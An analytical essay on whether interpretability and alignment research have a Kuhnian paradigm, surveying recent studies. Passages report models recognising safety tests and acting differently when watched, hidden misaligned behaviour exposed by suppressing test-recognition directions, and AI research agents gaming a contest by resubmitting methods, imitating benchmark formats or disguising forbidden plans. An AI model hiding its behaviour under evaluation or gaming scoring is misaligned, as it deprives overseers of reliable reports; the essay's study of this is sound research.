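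Someone else complained that Sharkey had left out the large literature on explainable machine learning. In their view, researchers coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, from methods with known weaknesses, and then ran into the same weaknesses. If this is right, researchers could have foreseen some of the anomalies without help from neuroscience.

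Sharkey conceded that the answer depends on which parent field one chooses. He held that interpretability has a paradigm as a branch of computational neuroscience, but accepted that people could validly call it pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning, where it has had to fight for recognition and for an agreed set of facts. Biology is another candidate. In Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, Josh Batson of Anthropic describes the work as "very much a biological type of analysis".

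In 1969 Kuhn advised identifying a community by its members' contacts, which is a less subjective way to choose. Sharkey was surprised by how few neuroscientists had taken up the study of large AI models, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from AI companies, independent research groups and universities. An author list is weak evidence, but this one suggests a separate community that borrowed from neuroscience. Such a community could have adopted some parts of the older paradigm and not others.

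### The parts of the field

The table follows five parts of the field through Sharkey's two waves, with a likely source for each.

| Part | About 2012–2021 | From 2022 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of representation | Networks represent properties of their inputs | Unchanged | Neuroscience and connectionism |
| Unit of study | The neuron | The feature | Neuroscience |
| Main tools | Inputs that most activate a neuron | The same for features, plus sparse autoencoders | Neuroscience |
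| Networks studied | Mostly image classifiers | Mostly language models | Machine learning |
| What counts as a contribution | Finding readable structure | The same, plus scores for sparsity and accurate rebuilding | Both fields |

The unit of study and the main tool changed at about the same time, because researchers adopted sparse autoencoders to find features. The idea of representation stayed the same, and finding readable structure still counted as a contribution. This pattern is closer to the staggered change that Laudan and Galison described than to the replacement of a whole package, even a small one.

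Tan and Sharkey also disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharkey is right that researchers have shared an idea of representation and a set of methods from the beginning, but they still lack an established theory of what they are looking for, as Tan argues. Sharkey's own list begins with the missing definition of a feature. When asked whether his colleagues would work differently if they accepted that the field has a paradigm, Sharkey said he wasn't sure the question had much practical importance.

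### Parameter decomposition in a small language model

Sharkey's proposal has since had a proper trial. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a team that includes Sharkey, applied a new version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its weight matrices, W, as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece c responds to one input direction, v_c, and writes its result along one output direction, u_c. The team allowed 38,912 pieces, and the model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text. To check that the rest were unnecessary, the team trained the method against both random combinations of removals and combinations chosen to do damage.

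The results bear directly on the fifth anomaly. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The method also found pieces that work across several attention heads, which helps with the sixth anomaly.

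The copy is still rough. With every piece switched on, it performed as well as the original model had after 82 per cent of its training. When the team kept only the pieces that seemed to matter for each input, or removed others at random, the figure fell to between 8 and 27 per cent. A short search for damaging removals did moderate harm, but a search eight times as long made the copy's output almost unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a copy should not necessarily resist such attacks completely. Their method clearly beat transcoders when each had its usual training, but not when they trained both for the same goals.

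This comparison makes Shai's doubt look reasonable. The new method changes the unit of study, but the team judged it by sparsity, accuracy and readability, the same standards that researchers apply to transcoders. Supporters of either approach can therefore see where the new method falls short, which would be harder if the whole framework had changed.

### The turn towards practical goals

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda helped make prominent, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal. The team said that this was not really mechanistic interpretability, but that it was unimportant whether it was.

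The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It came to think that its scores on this task had taught it little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

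Its main example was Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had unexpectedly shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests but had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, it showed misaligned behaviour in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler technique.

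One critic replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so a demand for visible usefulness may drive out the most important science. The team granted that this might be true and thought some of the field should continue curiosity-driven work. Another reader welcomed the change, quoting Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems researchers recognise as acute.

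The order of events matters for Sharkey's account because the team lost confidence in sparse autoencoders partly because it had adopted a new standard. The team doubted that it could have reached that verdict confidently under the old standard. Researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders meet the new one. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) describes two papers that reach opposite conclusions on whether sparse autoencoders can steer models better than simple baselines.

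### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, one of the year's most ambitious studies. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A small change to the activations in a middle layer alters the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

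J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations in layer ℓ at position t in a text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. From J_ℓ they derived one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. When the activations point strongly in a word's direction, the model is generally disposed to use that word now or later.

When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five on request, the method picked up "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. Suppressing these directions left the model's writing fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes showed that the model had recognised a test, and removing the corresponding directions could expose harmful tendencies. The method finds only concepts that fit a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues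 call it imperfect.

Their work supports Sharkey's claim about inheritance. They compare the directions to a global workspace, a proposed brain system that makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that a neuroscientific model of this kind "inspired much of our work". Two of that model's creators, Dehaene and Naccache, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) over several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

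The study also keeps the central assumption of the second wave, that activations are sums of a few features, each with its own direction. But the directions come from the model's vocabulary, so the researchers didn't need a sparse autoencoder, the second wave's main tool, to learn them.

### Whether the field is in crisis

Many researchers lost confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes 2024–25 as a confused and miserable time for the field. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the field is still largely qualitative and has no shared formal definition of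 a "mechanistic description".

Sharkey followed Kuhn in treating a turn to philosophy as another sign of crisis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that philosophers should help clarify the field's concepts, but most of its authors work at a centre for the philosophy of AI or in philosophy departments. The paper is therefore better evidence that philosophers want to help than that interpretability researchers have turned to philosophy.

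By Kuhn's definition, a crisis requires a community to lose confidence in its paradigm. Many researchers lost confidence in one technique, sparse autoencoders, and some groups also lost confidence in the goal of complete understanding. But researchers mostly kept the idea that networks represent features as directions, and Anthropic was getting striking results with it both before and after Sharkey declared a crisis. The mood varied between research groups, as it did in quantum theory in the early 1920s. The evidence therefore supports a local crisis over sparse autoencoders much better than a crisis in the whole field.

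No single successor has emerged either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, sorts current work into three "complementary paradigms": explaining trained models, studying how mechanisms develop during training, and designing networks that are easier to understand. It predicts that each will help the others.

Even the anomaly that ended the first wave is in dispute again. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that the neuron for foxes and cars actually detects pointed objects, since it also fires for cats' faces but not for a dobermann's. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so the result depends mostly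 on what counts as one meaning. Nanda objects that explaining some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete explanation, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. If the estimate survives such objections, many polysemantic neurons will turn out to resemble the motion of the moon's perigee, which seemed to contradict Newton's theory until better tools resolved the discrepancy.

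## Describing alignment research part by part

We learn little about what interpretability researchers share from a yes-or-no answer on whether their field has a paradigm. We would learn even less from such an answer about alignment as a whole, because it is more varied. We can instead ask which researchers share each part of a paradigm. Methods, instruments and aims need their own rows because Laudan and Galison found that they can change separately.

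Three groups illustrate the range of alignment research: one trains models further on human or AI feedback, one evaluates how models behave, and one works on agent foundations, usually without experiments on particular models.

In the table, a group counts as sharing something if its members can rely on it without first arguing for it. The ratings are the author's judgements, based on work from 2025 and 2026, and no survey has tested them. The ratings for agent foundations are the least certain because they rely mainly on Dovetail's short account of its own field.

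| Part | Training from feedback | Behavioural evaluation | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Mostly shared: reduce a named failure without making the model less capable | Mostly shared: find out how a model will behave before people rely on it | Partly shared: a cluster of questions about agents and goals |
| Model solutions that others copy | Shared: a few published training recipes | Partly shared: well-known benchmarks and audits | Few or none for the main questions |
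| Methods | Shared: further training on chosen examples or preferences | Shared: fixed tests, deliberate attacks, simulated conversations | Partly shared: proof and conceptual argument |
| Measuring instruments | Shared, and mostly taken from evaluation | Shared, but less reliable when models recognise tests | None |
| Standards of success | Shared for scores, disputed for what the scores imply | The same | Shared for whether a proof is valid, disputed for whether it matters |
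| Aims | Disputed | Disputed | Mostly shared: understand very capable future agents |

The first two columns overlap because researchers who train models usually judge the results with tests that evaluators built, and many people do both kinds of work.

### Puzzles with agreed scores

It would be hard to hold a contest between alignment researchers and say who had won if they had no common puzzles. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a contest between human researchers and AI agents. It covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked a small open model and three to five public benchmarks.

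They scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't do well by neglecting a benchmark.

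Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and post the result for the other agents to see. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and disqualified any method that clearly weakened the trained model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

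For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods mostly still worked in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over in this way.

The 28 human researchers each had a paper on at least one of the failures, and they averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

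Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people's single attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

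The rules of the contest matter more than who won for the question about paradigms. Both sides worked on named failures, using scores they had not invented for the contest. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, so taking part doesn't prove that the researchers thought the benchmarks were the right ones. But all of them had already chosen to publish on at least one of these failures.

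The agents also copied earlier solutions, much as Kuhn said scientists copy exemplars. Almost all of their methods for reducing sycophancy (98 per cent) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a published technique. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. This is weaker evidence about people, because all the agents ran on the same model and read the same literature survey, and human researchers might have tried a wider range of methods.

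Puzzles in other studies have the same form. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Their study and Chen's both came out of Anthropic's research fellowship, so the two are not independent evidence of what the field accepts. The public benchmarks in Chen's study are better evidence because they come from many research groups.

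In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier set agents to work on weak-to-strong generalisation. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap, while two of the researchers recovered 23 per cent after spending seven days tuning existing methods. Wen and colleagues chose this problem because a computer can grade the outcome, "unlike most of today's alignment research". When they tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

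The two studies also differ on whether spreading effort over different approaches helps. Wen's agents did better when each started from a different research direction, and without such directions they soon converged on a few approaches. Chen's agents did no better when given different human ideas to start from. So even for puzzles with a clear score, we don't yet know how much variety a group of researchers needs.

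A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as a solution, and some agents broke them. Chen and colleagues classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan, and methods of these last two kinds never reached the top three for any failure.

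The study is good evidence that part of alignment research already has something like normal science, but it is too narrow to show how large that part is. Nobody can compete to fix a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper's title, which mentions only "well-characterized" failures, is more accurate than the broader title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

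### Tests that models can recognise

Researchers who train models and those who evaluate them both assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently during it, and its benchmark score would then be misleading.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

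The measurement needed correcting. Earlier researchers had put the same questions to every model, but questions that worked well on one could work badly on another. The scores also depended on which model had produced the records of real use, because every judge rated one version of Claude as more natural than the other models. Regnault had a similar problem with mercury thermometers, whose readings depended on the type of glass. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and adjusted the scores for the source of the records.

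The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently because of it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do. In the experiments in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models hardly ever mentioned being tested.

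But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only the model's internal activations. The classifiers might have detected a difference in style, so their success doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested. The paper also says that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable.

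Regnault never had to consider whether the air in his thermometer behaved differently while he was reading it. If it had, his test of comparability would not have helped, because two instruments can agree perfectly when what they measure reacts to both in the same way. Likewise, several benchmarks that a model can recognise may agree and all be wrong.

So far researchers have tried to fix tests of model behavior instead of abandoning them. When Chen and colleagues moved to larger models, for instance, they rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being tested. Interpretability may also help, since researchers can sometimes suppress a model's recognition of a test and observe how it then behaves.

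### What the field is for

Researchers agree less about aims. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on which research belongs to AI safety, the broader field that includes alignment. They describe three competing views. The broadest includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second limits the field, wholly or mainly, to research on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude theoretical arguments about what advanced agents will want.

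Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many researchers would accept the widest definition if asked, but often talk and act as though a narrower one were correct. Their evidence is a selection of papers and mission statements, so it shows that the disagreement exists but not how many people are on each side. They argue for the widest definition, partly because it would bring more kinds of expertise into policy decisions. That definition puts work on biased hiring software in the same field as work on preventing an AI from seizing power.

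In practice, AI safety and AI ethics researchers form different communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to sort them into safety and ethics. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. Both camps use the word "alignment", but Roytburg and Miller think safety researchers treat it as a problem of control and ethics researchers as one of justice. They also find that the two camps share almost no standards of evidence. Safety researchers attack a model to find dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit systems for social bias.

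Some of these figures make the split look sharper than it is. About half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both camps. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, rather than from a fragile link between the camps. A more robust result is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs from opposite camps could reach each other in five steps through co-authors, compared with 21.5 per cent for shuffled labels. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much alignment research appears.

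People who disagree about aims can still use the same tests. The ten failures in Chen's contest included social bias and privacy violation, which ethics researchers have long studied, alongside deception and power seeking. The researchers scored all ten the same way, much as chemists with different aims all used the balance. Roytburg and Miller want more shared tests, and propose benchmarks that a model can pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating social groups fairly. Such a benchmark would not settle which harms matter most, but safety and ethics researchers could both learn from the results.

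### Proposed standards of evidence

A score is useful only if researchers agree on how much to conclude from it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes eight principles for deciding this. One would require at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim.

Navaie checked ten published alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. All four papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and robustness reported results for worst cases or deliberate attacks, but none of the six on human feedback or interpretability did.

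Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie coded them alone. He calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28 per cent. Papers about attacks can also be expected to report attacks. Still, the split suggests that researchers in different parts of the field expect different kinds of evidence.

Navaie adds a worst-case safety margin to Kuhn's list of scientific values. Like the others, it leaves room for interpretation, since two researchers may both want a large margin but disagree about which worst case to plan for. Navaie tries to reduce this ambiguity with a scoring guide. A second person used it on three papers and gave the same score 83 per cent of the time, which suggests that people can apply the guide consistently but not that the field accepts it.

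Some of the proposed practices are already in limited use. Chen's agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw any results, and the system then froze the text so that they could not change their explanation. Human alignment researchers are not required to do the same, so the eight principles are better evidence of missing practices than of shared ones.

### Where the history is a poor guide

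Chemists argued about water's formula for fifty years while its composition stayed the same, but alignment researchers study models that companies replace every year or sooner. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need revising as models improve and the tasks become too easy. An anomaly may also disappear unexplained when a company withdraws the model, and a method that worked on last year's models may fail on this year's.

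Alignment researchers also change what they study. One who invents a popular training method alters the next models that everyone else will examine, whereas chemists who wrote water's formula as HO did not alter water. In this respect the field is closer to engineering than to most of the sciences Kuhn discussed. The radar laboratory is a better comparison than the study of gases, though its physicists worked with electromagnetic fields, whose laws stayed the same.

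Companies also control access to the most capable models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The corrected model closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment unless Anthropic gives them that early version. Mouse researchers faced a milder form of this problem when much of their work took place in private facilities. By contrast, the rival chemists of the nineteenth century could generally prepare the same substances and check one another's results.

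Alignment research may differ most from the science Kuhn described in having a deadline. Kuhn allowed scientists to leave a stubborn problem to a later generation, but alignment researchers who expect dangerous systems soon don't think they can. Navaie compares their position to what Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz called post-normal science in 1993, in which facts are uncertain, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought such research needs reviewers beyond the specialists. Kuhn gave specialists almost complete authority over what counts as a solution, so his account offers little help here.

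These differences make it risky to predict from history how alignment will develop. They are less of a problem for describing what researchers currently share, although the description would need frequent updates.

### A longer description and the case for the short word

A writer with room for one sentence could say that researchers who train and test current models share puzzles, methods and benchmarks, but the field has no agreed standard for judging what their results imply about more capable models. With a second sentence, the writer could add that researchers disagree about which harms the field exists to prevent, and that researchers in agent foundations share questions but have few solved problems to copy.

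Describing the field part by part is more informative than calling it "pre-paradigmatic" because people can act on the description. A funder could pay for many more attempts to fix the failures that have agreed scores, and separately support research into which tests will remain valid for later models. A newcomer would know which foundations to take for granted and which are still disputed. A critic could show that one part of the description is wrong without having to define a paradigm.

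There is still a good case for the short word. Few people will repeat two sentences every time they mention the state of the field, and a list of shared parts can make a field sound healthier than it is. The missing standard is also an important gap. Bowkis and colleagues include choosing research directions and interpreting test results among the tasks that people judge badly. If they are right, researchers could share every benchmark and training method in the table and still be unable to tell whether they were making progress on the problem that worries them most.

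"Pre-paradigmatic" is also close to Kuhn's later view that a mature field gives its researchers good reason to expect success. Alignment researchers have such a reason when they try to reduce sycophancy in a small model, but they don't yet have one for systems much more capable than themselves. The word's main drawback is its prefix, which suggests that a single paradigm is on its way. A writer who keeps the word can avoid most of the confusion by specifying what is missing, as in "pre-paradigmatic about how to judge evidence on future systems".
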